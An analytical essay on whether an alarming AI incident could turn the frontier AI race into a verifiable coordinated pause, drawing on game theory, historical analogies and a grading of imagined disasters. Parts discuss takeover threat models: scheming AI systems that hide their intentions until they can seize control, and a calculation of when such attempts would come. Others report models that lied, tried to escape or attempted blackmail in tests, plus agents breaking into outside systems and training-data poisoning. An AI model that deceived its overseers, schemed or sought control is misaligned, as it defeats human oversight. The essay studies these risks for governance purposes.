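# Could a Shock or Public Alarm Turn the AI Race into a Coordinated Pause?

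## What it would take for a shock to end a race

A handful of companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability that exists. In June, Fortune (2026) listed the American contenders as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses figures from the research group Epoch to put Chinese developers about seven months behind on average. The governments of the United States and China are also competing, each wary of letting the other lead. This is a race in the sense that each developer and each state pushes ahead because it expects its rivals to do so.

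That definition makes the race depend on expectations, which can change quickly. This raises the question of whether a frightening event or widespread public fear could lead the rivals to maintain a joint pause. The question became more pressing after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026.

Stopping alone looks like a bad choice to every leading AI company. More than 1,200 employees of these companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition that summer, and according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down. Some of that pressure comes from investors. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above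 a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason not to announce a slowdown. Competition with China is another obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

The fear about China may be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's analysis estimates that Chinese developers would trail American ones by 13 to 14 months without what they learn from American models, methods and data. If so, an American slowdown would slow them too. But the fear can drive a race even if it is mistaken, as long as the people making the decisions believe it.

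A coordinated pause is a verifiable halt or marked slowdown by the leading developers, each of which keeps to it on condition that the others do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how one could work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work, and the others stop theirs once they hear of it. Work resumes only after they have analysed the danger and put precautions in place. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, similarly says that a pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

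Much of the 2026 debate concerns "pacing", a looser term than "pause". Amodei uses it to mean slower improvement without a halt to training, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the petition does not ask for a pause. Pacing can amount to a coordinated pause if the slowdown is substantial and rivals jointly bind themselves to it. A delay that one developer imposes on itself and can end at will is instead a voluntary pause.

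### Two views of what a shock can do

A shock is a sudden event or change of mood that disturbs the present arrangement, in whatever direction. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming shock, short of catastrophe, that people take as evidence of greater danger to come.

One reason for hope is that few of the people running the race seem to like it. Amodei thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he changed his mind about slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the July break-in. Others soon followed, and the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Only what executives were willing to say changed in those nine hours, but a bigger shock might move them from endorsements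 to an arrangement, since everyone would be alarmed at the same time and would know that the others were too.

Sceptics answer that a shock helps only when people are already almost ready to solve the problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a fantasy to expect a large enough shock to make the world "snap into working order". Its main comparison is with the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. On this account, AI developers cannot trace their failures that way, and instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rarer. Governments are also unprepared, so nobody would be in a position to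 make use of a shock. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) grades several imagined disasters against a list of criteria and reaches the compatible conclusion that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response.

### A race between two developers

Both views rest on an idea from game theory. A stable state, or equilibrium, is an arrangement in which no party gains by changing course alone, so it persists after small disturbances. Driving on the left is an example, because no driver gains by moving to the right while everyone else stays on the left, and one tourist on the wrong side doesn't change the custom. Driving on the right would be just as stable, but drivers will switch only if each expects the rest to switch at the same time. A horrific crash doesn't create that expectation, however much it frightens them.

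A shock could affect such an arrangement in three ways. It could change what the players believe about each other, change what they stand to gain or lose, or create new rules by opening the way to a law or treaty that somebody had blocked. A small example shows why it matters which of these happens.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. The numbers are illustrative and stand for whatever the developers care about.

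| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 5 each | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A races | A gets 7, B gets 0 | 2 each |

If B pauses, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore gains 2 by racing whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and both Axios and Martin compared the developers' position to it. Its only stable outcome is for both to race. Trust doesn't change this, because even if A believes B's sincere promise to pause, A still does better by racing.

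Now let alarm spread, so that both developers expect a loss L, which falls on both of them, whenever anyone races. (For a player who simply multiplies odds by damage, a 10% chance of a disaster costing 100 makes L equal to 10.) A's results become:

| | B pauses | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 5 | −L |
| A races | 7 − L | 2 − L |

Call q the chance, as A sees it, that B pauses. Then

value of pausing = 5q − L(1 − q)

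value of racing = 7q + 2(1 − q) − L = 5q + 2 − L

Subtract the second line from the first and what remains is qL − 2. Pausing is therefore better only if

q > 2/L

The condition compares the extra 2 that A still gets from racing with the expected loss that A avoids by pausing. Pausing spares A the loss L only if B also pauses, which has probability q, so the expected loss avoided is qL.

With L = 3, A will pause only if it is more than 67% confident that B will too. With L = 10, the threshold falls to 20%. Alarm that raises L therefore greatly reduces the confidence A needs. But a player who is sure that its rival will race will still race, however large L is, because the disaster will happen either way and racing still gains it 2.

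Once L exceeds 2, the game has two stable states, one in which both pause and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a rabbit each. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post from August 2026, stresses that, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both players in a stag hunt prefer to cooperate if each can be assured that the other will.

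This result depends heavily on the assumption that the loss is as large with one racer as with two. In a 2023 Time article, Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the technology's risks, noted that simple arms-race models leave out, among other things, how much the danger grows when another party speeds up. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice, where one person sprinting may drown everyone, including themselves. If a second racer added more than 2 to the expected loss, A would do better to pause even against a rival certain to race.

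The example also separates three things a shock could do. It could raise L by making people more afraid. It could also raise q, A's confidence in B, by producing good evidence. With L fixed at 3, an increase in q from 50% to 70% moves A from racing to pausing without anyone becoming more afraid. Finally, it could lead to rules. A reliably enforced penalty of more than 2 on racing makes pausing better for A whatever B does, even if L is zero, so A needs to trust only the enforcer, not B. A regulator could fill that role inside one country, but there is no obvious candidate between countries, and as Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* observes, no treaty obliges rival governments to accept the same limits.

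A shock can also change two of these quantities at once, in opposite directions. Suppose A and B are both pausing, with L at 3 and each 70% confident that the other will keep pausing. An alarming incident raises L to 10 but also convinces each that the other will now try to seize the technology, so confidence drops to 15%. Each now needs only 20% confidence to keep pausing, but neither has it, and the pause collapses even though both are more frightened than before. An incident may also make racing alone look more valuable. If that value rises from 7 to 12, then at L = 10 the confidence A needs rises from 20% to 40%.

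### Four conditions

For a shock to turn a race into a lasting pause, four things have to be true.

1. A lasting pause must exist as a possible state. In the example it exists once L exceeds 2. In the world it also depends on whether anyone can catch a cheat. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever carries on in secret could inherit the lead. If cheats go unseen, there may be no level of fear at which a pause holds.

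2. The world must be close enough to that state. Distance here means the gap between the confidence rivals have in each other and the confidence they would need. With q at 15% and L at 10, a modest reassurance is enough. With q at 2%, the expected loss would have to climb above 100. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", whom Fortune (2026) quoted in July, wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, which suggests that the gap is wide.

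3. The push must go the right way. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the case of a startling military success for AI-written drone software. Generals who saw it would probably want more AI. A cyberattack could likewise end in more spending on AI for defence.

4. The push must come in time. Anthropic noted that the verification regimes behind earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems with little or no human work, could shorten the time further. Yet a shock that comes very early may be too mild to convince anyone.

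The hopeful and sceptical views differ most over the second condition. Someone who believes that developers already want to stop and lack only assurance will think a moderate shock could end the race. *Will there be warning shots?* describes a world with hardly any of the necessary parts in place, where even a bigger shock would not remove the need to build them. Disagreement about the danger complicates matters further, because L is what each player believes it to be. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, even compelling warnings fail to bring joint action when rivals suspect exaggeration.

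### How to recognise a coordinated pause

After an alarming event, companies and governments announce many things, most of which are not coordinated pauses. Four features help distinguish the ones that are.

A coordinated pause covers every developer that could take the lead if the others stopped. It restricts the work that makes models more capable. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on computing power or automated AI research, which slow that work, from longer safety tests before release, which delay public access while the developer keeps building. Rivals, or outsiders they trust, can check that each developer is complying. Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators in each company, with access like that of an employee. The pause also still holds after the event has left the news and repetition has made similar events seem ordinary, a process known as normalisation.

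By these marks, Anthropic's most recent delay is a voluntary pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had put off training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay is at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and is meant to improve security and alignment. It restrains something that matters, since much of a new model's capability comes from the first large stage of training, but it covers only one developer, and Anthropic decides when it ends. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, though it granted that the company had already mentioned a delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. In June, Anthropic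 had said it expected to slow down or stop if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. That would be a coordinated pause, but the other developers have not yet done so.

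## The arguments over how close the world is to a lasting pause

No rival has yet taken up Anthropic's offer to stop if the others verifiably stop. Whether a shock could change that depends on how close developers and governments are to being able to keep a pause. Nobody can measure this directly, so people argue from comparisons with the Apollo programme, COVID, the atomic bomb, and some students who sat still while a room filled with smoke. Some of these comparisons are much stronger than others.

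### Learning from a failure and stopping after one

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a failure helps only people who can work out what went wrong. In *Will there be warning shots?* they go through what NASA learned from the Apollo 1 fire. The engineers traced it to a silver-plated copper wire, whose insulation a moving door had worn away, near a cooling line that tended to leak. Pure oxygen and flammable materials in the cabin fed the flames. The hatch wouldn't open until someone vented the cabin, and the vent controls were behind the fire. An engineer can fix every one of these things. (The main text claims that NASA worked out "exactly" what went wrong, while a footnote speaks only of probable causes. The argument survives either way.)

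By contrast, they compare AI developers to alchemists, who watched colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after widely reported cases of psychosis and suicide, even though the companies had kept adjusting their models.

Yudkowsky had made a more general version of the argument eight years earlier in an essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where he called it "the law of continued failure". His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with a nine-digit number, evidently modeled on the American Social Security number. The law predicts that the country will not fix the problem even after thieves expose a hundred million of these numbers, because a country able to fix it would never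 have relied on such a number. By this reasoning, it makes sense to hope that one more prod will make an institution act sensibly only if the institution already does almost everything right.

The Apollo comparison is hard to fault as an account of how people learn to build a dangerous machine safely. It therefore bears on whether a scare would teach developers to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely, but much less on whether a scare could make them stop. NASA needed to find the wire because it wanted to fly again. If it had only wanted no more astronauts to burn, it could have stopped launching without finding the wire. A prince could likewise have shut the alchemists' workshops without knowing which substance was driving them mad. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves end by pointing out that humanity can choose not to build superintelligence.

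To stop, rivals need shared rules and a way to catch cheating, and most of this doesn't exist yet. But negotiators and inspectors can do this work without understanding what goes on inside a neural network. So a weaker version of the closeness argument holds. The world lacks the institutions for a lasting pause, but pausing may take far less knowledge than building AI safely.

Another problem with the law of continued failure is that it infers incompetence from a bad outcome. In the stag hunt described earlier, two competent developers can both end up racing without any error in their reasoning. A public event that changed what each expected of the other could lead both to pause without making either more competent. The banks are a difficult case for this reply, though. A bank that stops using the nine-digit number on its own inconveniences itself while the others carry on, so the banks'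 problem is also partly one of coordination, and large leaks of these numbers have not solved it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also supply a good counterexample to the idea that a shock can only help a world that nearly understands its problem. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some American officials already wanted that government gone, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way, if people in governments around the world were ready beforehand. On this account, a shock could help even if the world doesn't understand AI, as long as there are people with a plan and access to power. That is a much lower bar than NASA's. However, a lasting pause needs at least two states, unlike a war, which one state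 can start by itself.

### What COVID suggests about governments

Sceptics most often cite COVID as a test of how governments respond to a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* puts the pandemic's toll at between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Biosecurity specialists had worried for years about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious. Researchers still dispute whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, since few scientists do it and, in their view, society gets almost nothing from it. Yet they found that such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025.

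Governments did not restrain a small field with little money behind it, even after a catastrophe that everyone on Earth lived through. AI should be harder to restrain, because some of the world's most valuable companies are behind it and many people find the danger speculative. Anyone who expects governments to act sensibly after an AI disaster needs to explain why they would do better than they did after the earlier catastrophe.

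One possible answer is that a single case is weak evidence. How weak depends on what one thought beforehand, and some made-up numbers help to show this. Suppose that someone is 30% confident that governments are "responsive", meaning that they generally act sensibly after a big enough warning. Even responsive governments botch some issues. Say that they had a 40% chance of failing on virus research, while unresponsive governments had a 95% chance. After seeing the failure, this person's confidence should be

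0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 15%

The failure halves the person's confidence but leaves a fair amount of hope. If the virus case was so easy that responsive governments would have failed only 10% of the time, however, the person's confidence falls to 4%.

The disagreement depends on how easy the virus case really was. It was very easy on paper, but the uncertainty about the pandemic's origin meant that nobody had to accept that research had killed anyone, and the issue became politicised. An AI disaster with an obvious cause would remove that uncertainty, but it probably wouldn't prevent the issue from being politicised.

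A different answer is that governments sometimes manage hard things while failing at easier ones. They have kept the number of nuclear-armed states small, although many states have had strong reasons to want a bomb. That was plausibly harder than banning a type of experiment that few people care about. If difficulty doesn't predict where governments fail, their failure at the easier task is weaker evidence that they would fail at the harder one.

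The nuclear case offers only limited hope for a pause, however. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and both could pressure allies who depended on them for protection. They kept their own weapons, whereas a coordinated pause in AI would require the leaders in AI to restrain themselves. The comparison does suggest that if Washington and Beijing ever agreed on a pause, they could probably make most other countries go along with it.

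Governments also see AI as a matter of national security, which was never really true of gain-of-function research. They may therefore take a warning about AI more seriously, but the same view may well lead defence ministries to buy more AI.

A warning might also work without governments, by changing what developers do, and COVID is not evidence against this. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier statement by Amodei that there was "a decent chance" that much more significant action would eventually be warranted, depending on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. He moved toward such action when the July break-in provided something like that evidence.

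He shifted to calling for restraint, and news of a delay at one company followed in November. Developers can respond to a warning faster than legislatures can, but they cannot penalise a rival that carries on. Companies acting alone could plausibly produce a slowdown of some months. A lasting pause would still need governments, and the pandemic remains a fair guide to what governments do by default.

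### Smoke and fire alarms

People have to recognise a warning before they can act on it, and Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is mainly about this problem. It starts from an experiment that Latané and Darley ran in 1968, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Of the students sitting alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

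The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their worry to avoid looking foolish, then takes everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky observed that a fire alarm gets people out even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. Game theorists call this shared awareness common knowledge.

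Yudkowsky argued that the warning signs from AI would always be ambiguous, like smoke without a fire alarm. People can always explain away an impressive feat by deciding that the task was easier than they had thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the main lesson was that a machine can play chess without much general intelligence. Experts are not reliable alarms either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI luminaries to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute where Yudkowsky works, announced the essay and highlighted the choice it leaves readers, between acting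 despite the uncertainty and failing to act until it is too late to help much.

Nine years on, the essay has a mixed record. Yudkowsky imagined that shortly before the end, people would still be dismissing the danger because no AI could hold a sensible conversation. Chatbots have been able to do that for years, and people kept arguing anyway, much as he expected. But he also predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles against fear of human extinction. Instead, they endorsed a slower pace in quick succession in September 2026, which made it respectable for people to worry in public and at almost the same time, much of what he thought a fire alarm does.

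*What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), by the essayist Gwern, takes the doubt about recognition further. It argues that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, never something they simply observe. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore promised nothing, because only events that convince them will count. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users. People found the threats hilarious because Sydney couldn't carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, users made memes about it, and everyone got used to it. In Gwern's view, any early attempt by a weak system will look amateurish in this way, like a small child coldly threatening to kill someone.

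*Will there be warning shots?* recalls that around 2010 people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Researchers have since seen models do both in laboratory tests, and attempt blackmail as well. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as "a collective shrug".

Gwern's argument depends on defining a warning shot narrowly, as an event in which nothing bad happens, because otherwise people would call it a disaster. But Apollo 1 killed three astronauts and still served as a warning about later flights. An AI incident with real victims would be much harder to dismiss than Sydney was. People could still disagree about what it was a warning of, so that part of Gwern's objection holds.

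Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky that fire alarms don't work the way he described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of part of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed put despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths shop in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly hoped to finish their meals. Yet people do escape most dangers. Grace thinks they do so as evidence accumulates and discussion escalates, with a few brave people risking embarrassment early on. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. She granted that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI.

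If Grace is right, many small events could have the same effect as one large one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* also allows for this, though it is generally pessimistic about single events. For example, a person might think there is a 1% chance that AI seriously threatens humanity, and that each new incident is twice as likely if the threat is real as if it isn't. Ten such incidents would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise this person's estimate to 91%.

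Someone who also starts at 1% but reasons as Gwern describes would find each harmless near miss slightly reassuring. If they consider each incident only 0.8 times as likely when the threat is real as when it isn't, the same ten incidents lower their estimate to 0.1%.

Both calculations treat each incident as fresh news, which overstates its effect, because once people expect such incidents, the next one barely changes their views in either direction. But the example shows why the number of incidents doesn't determine the outcome by itself. The outcome depends on what people already thought a near miss would mean. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* attacks advocates of AI safety for overlooking this. Its author reports that many allies say they just have to hope for warning shots, as though a disaster would show everyone that the advocates had been right.

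A comment on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a good counterargument. The commenter agrees that natural fire alarms are rare but argues that their rarity is the problem, because without them nothing establishes common knowledge.

This matters more for a pause than it did for Grace's question, because a developer that pauses alone is not safe, whereas someone who walks out of a smoky room is safe whatever the others do. Gradual persuasion could convince every executive in private and still leave each unsure whether their rivals agree. In the earlier example's terms, it would raise L, the loss they expect from a race, without raising q, their confidence that a rival will pause.

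The tests in the *Coordinated Pausing* proposal would be fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense, provided that the developers agreed on them before they needed them. His argument is a strong reason not to wait for an alarm to appear by itself, but a much weaker reason to think that people can't create one.

### Whether the powerful need a disaster

A pause may not require a shock. Most of the dangers that governments regulated only after a disaster did not threaten the people in government, so politicians could wait for the accident and then respond to the outcry. AI is different if a single incident could kill everyone, politicians included, with no smaller disaster beforehand. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat the prospect of war with a rival power. On this view, people already care enough about staying alive but have not given the danger enough attention or understood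 it, and campaigners can change that without a disaster.

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent, because governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had detonated one. Unfortunately, they responded by building one. After the war, both the United States and the Soviet Union claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament, but they failed to agree on the details. Fear for one's own life raises L but doesn't raise q, and can even lower q, since a leader who is afraid of AI may be just as afraid of a rival getting it first.

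Another objection is that people act on what they feel more than on what they know. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a small example. The author knew that some of their habits were unhealthy but felt fine and ignored the risk. Then a routine blood test at work showed a high level of triglycerides, a type of fat. The author changed the habits almost immediately, despite having learned nothing new about their effects. A minister may likewise know about the risks of AI without acting on them.

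The example is a good one, but it doesn't fully support the objection. The essayist responded to a number on a test result, without having a heart attack. If leaders are like this, a demonstration or a sufficiently concrete scenario might move them without anyone being hurt.

A better reason to doubt that understanding will be enough is institutional. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments are often reactive by design, and find it hard to justify large costs now to prevent an abstract and uncertain technical risk later. After an incident, advocates can ask them to respond to a demonstrated failure, which is a much more familiar request. So a minister who is privately convinced may still need an incident to persuade colleagues and voters.

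*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a warning shot as convincing if it leaves more than half of policymakers wanting to stop AI development. The argument from self-interest would have to win similar support without a warning shot. It shows that the powerful could become alarmed without a disaster, but it gives no reason to think they would all become alarmed together, or trust one another if they did.

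### Systems that fail early

The last argument is that any disaster people live to learn from will come from an AI system weaker than one that could take control. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." If a system wants to take control and is capable of it, a failed attempt will get it shut down, so it has every reason to seem harmless until it is sure of winning.

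A disaster of that kind is easy to misread. In their main example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon, and the AI companies might respond by arguing for more advanced AI. They might say that the real problem is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defending against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have detected the trick. Early failures may also be misleadingly small, because an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

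The weak point is the assumption that a scheming model would be patient and competent. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives several reasons to expect clumsier ones. Developers frequently retrain and replace their models, so a model that expects to lose its present goals before it is strong enough to win might make a desperate attempt early. Models also have uneven abilities, so one might be excellent at breaking into computers but terrible at judging whether it could get away with it. Slow or stalled progress would also leave more time for something to go wrong in public.

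The number of scheming systems also matters, because if there are many, the most overconfident one will act first. Suppose that a successful takeover needs 20 months of preparation, and that 100 systems estimate this figure independently. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months. The lowest of the 100 will typically be about 10 months, so the first attempt comes far too early and probably fails. With only three systems, the lowest estimate will typically be between 16 and 17 months, so the first attempt has a much better chance of succeeding.

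The number of different schemers may be closer to three than to 100, because there are not many separate frontier models and copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, even if a developer runs thousands of them. A very cautious system could also add a wide margin to its estimate. Premature attempts are therefore likely if there are many different schemers, but quite uncertain if there are few.

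After the July break-in, readers went back to *Preparing for a warning shot* and commented that this seemed to be the kind of event it had described, a public display of misalignment that fell short of catastrophe. Weaker systems do fail visibly and early, so the older expectation that everything would look fine until humanity had already lost now looks wrong.

This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's case less than it might seem. They expected weak systems to misbehave in public and predicted that people would draw the wrong lesson. The July break-in can't easily be blamed on AI in the wrong hands, because the agents belonged to the developer, but anyone who wants a reassuring explanation can still blame the security around the agents. Early failures by weak systems also don't show that stronger systems will be equally clumsy, because people would see the same failures whether or not a later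 system was going to hide its intentions.

Another question is whether an event that convinces people of the danger would come while there is still time to act. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a researcher who, when asked what would change his mind about the danger, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. The paper says this would probably be too late, and warns that humanity could pass the point of no return without noticing.

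There may be no useful warning at all for that researcher. The July break-in was enough for Amodei, at least when combined with what he already knew about how fast AI was improving. People's thresholds evidently differ a great deal. A coordinated pause has to cover every developer that could take the lead, so it can't start until the last of them is convinced, and an incident that convinced Amodei may not have convinced that developer.

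## Which kinds of event could work

Because people need such different amounts of evidence, it helps to ask what kind of event could convince most of them at once. The 2026 analysis that graded several imagined disasters against a list of criteria is an attempt to answer this. Its authors share MIRI's position that companies should immediately stop pushing forward the frontier of general AI. They think an event needs eight things to produce effective action:

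- Likely: it could plausibly happen, given what people know now.
- Timely: it comes while there is still time to prevent something worse.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: it happens quickly enough that people experience a single moment and don't gradually get used to it.
- Unexpected: it falls well outside what its audience had thought plausible.
- Attributed: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not that is true.
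- Backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
- Response available: a well-formed policy is ready, with advocates in a position to push for it.

The authors don't grade events on the last criterion, because it depends mostly on what people have prepared beforehand.

The need for surprise follows from probability theory. After an event, a person's confidence that AI is dangerous should be no higher than their earlier confidence divided by the chance they gave the event. Take a minister who is 10% confident of the danger and 90% sure that hackers will soon use AI to black out a city. When the blackout comes, the minister's confidence can rise only to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%. If the minister had given the blackout a 20% chance, the limit would be 50%. (An expected event might still frighten people, or show each of them that the others are frightened.)

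An event that surprises one audience may not surprise another. A drone that beats ten others in a dogfight, for example, might astonish an air force but barely interest voters. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question which warning shots would matter to which decision makers.

### Five imagined disasters

The authors apply the other seven criteria to five kinds of event. The weaknesses below include both outright failures to meet a criterion and serious doubts about whether an event meets it.

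| Event | Main strengths | Where it fails or may fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Visceral, sudden, unexpected | Attribution: nobody may ever establish that AI helped. Backlash: AI would be part of the medical response. Timeliness: governments might be too overwhelmed to deal with AI. |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Visceral: much of it is secret. Sudden: armies have adopted it in small steps. Backlash: commanders like the results. |
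| Armed robots | Visceral | Sudden: people have got used to each step. Attribution: people may blame the police or the manufacturer. Backlash: robots spare soldiers' lives. |
| Much better drone software | Could come early and impress defence officials | Unexpected: it may look like ordinary progress. Backlash: officials will probably want more of it. |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Likely, visceral, fairly easy to attribute | Sudden and unexpected: attacks may grow gradually, and experts have long predicted them. Backlash: people may ask for AI defences. |

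Backlash is in doubt in all five cases. Attribution is a serious problem only for pandemics and robots.

Military command systems, for example, have changed greatly without a memorable moment. The American military began developing its Maven Smart System in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 of its personnel now use it. Image recognition made targeting about ten times faster, and language models then made it about five times faster again. Operators who were hostile to AI at first reportedly become less hostile as they use it.

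An incident involving robots could cause alarm more easily because people have learned to fear robots from films. Yet when drones dropped tear gas on people in 2018 and 2024, the outrage was regional and led to no lasting response. Ukraine's general staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%, and people who see machines destroyed in place of soldiers may well want their own army to buy robots too.

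### Who gets the blame

People might not blame AI for a pandemic even if it had helped cause one. Researchers still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators traced a new virus to a particular group, they would have to show that the group had needed AI, and the virus might hold no evidence of this. The best evidence would be the group's conversations with a chatbot, but the company running it might have deleted them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker would also spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored models.

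Real incidents already raise this problem. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its criteria on ten of them. In one, nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Another involved the Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence that planted disinformation for AI developers to collect as training data. An audit found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors identified the network. According to the paper, even a complete view across all the developers would not have revealed it.

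Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how confusing a disaster could be as it happened. In her example, an AI that controls intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients to minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some of those still following the story are arguing about end-of-life care.

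Even if people know that AI caused an event, it may not lead to a pause unless they blame the way the whole industry works. Communications researchers call this a thematic interpretation, as opposed to an episodic one, in which people blame one company or model. A thematic interpretation gives every developer a reason to stop, whereas after an episodic one, rivals can carry on while the blamed company fixes its product.

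### More AI as the answer

Cyberattacks are easier to attribute to AI. AI agents may be recognizable because they write code faster than any person could, and the company whose model the attackers used sometimes reports the attack.

Cyberattacks can also make a strong impression, but this has little to do with their technical sophistication. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack left little lasting impression outside the security community. In 2021, criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company suspended operations, and people queued to panic-buy petrol.

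The harder problem is that people may not want a pause after an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a large operation. The company asked why anyone should keep developing such models, and answered that the abilities that helped the attackers were also crucial for defence. People could make the same argument after a pandemic, because AI could help monitor sales of synthetic DNA. If a hostile state were behind the attack, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

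However, a government that wants AI for defence can still agree to a pause. It could use existing models to find and repair software flaws while forbidding companies to train more capable ones. Defence and a pause conflict only if defenders need the next generation of models to keep up with attackers. They might, but a pause that held would deny those models to most attackers too. So the authors may be too quick to count a demand for defensive AI as a failure, although companies have an obvious interest in using that demand to justify hurrying.

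The paper suggests that a military demonstration of AI, such as better drone software, would create hostility to AI only in governments that had fallen behind, if any. A coordinated pause also needs the agreement of the government that is ahead, which would have just seen how valuable its lead was.

### Elmore's three conditions

According to Elmore, a warning must meet three conditions to work. People must already know that such an event would mean AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They must be able to recognise the event quickly, and it must point to something they should do next.

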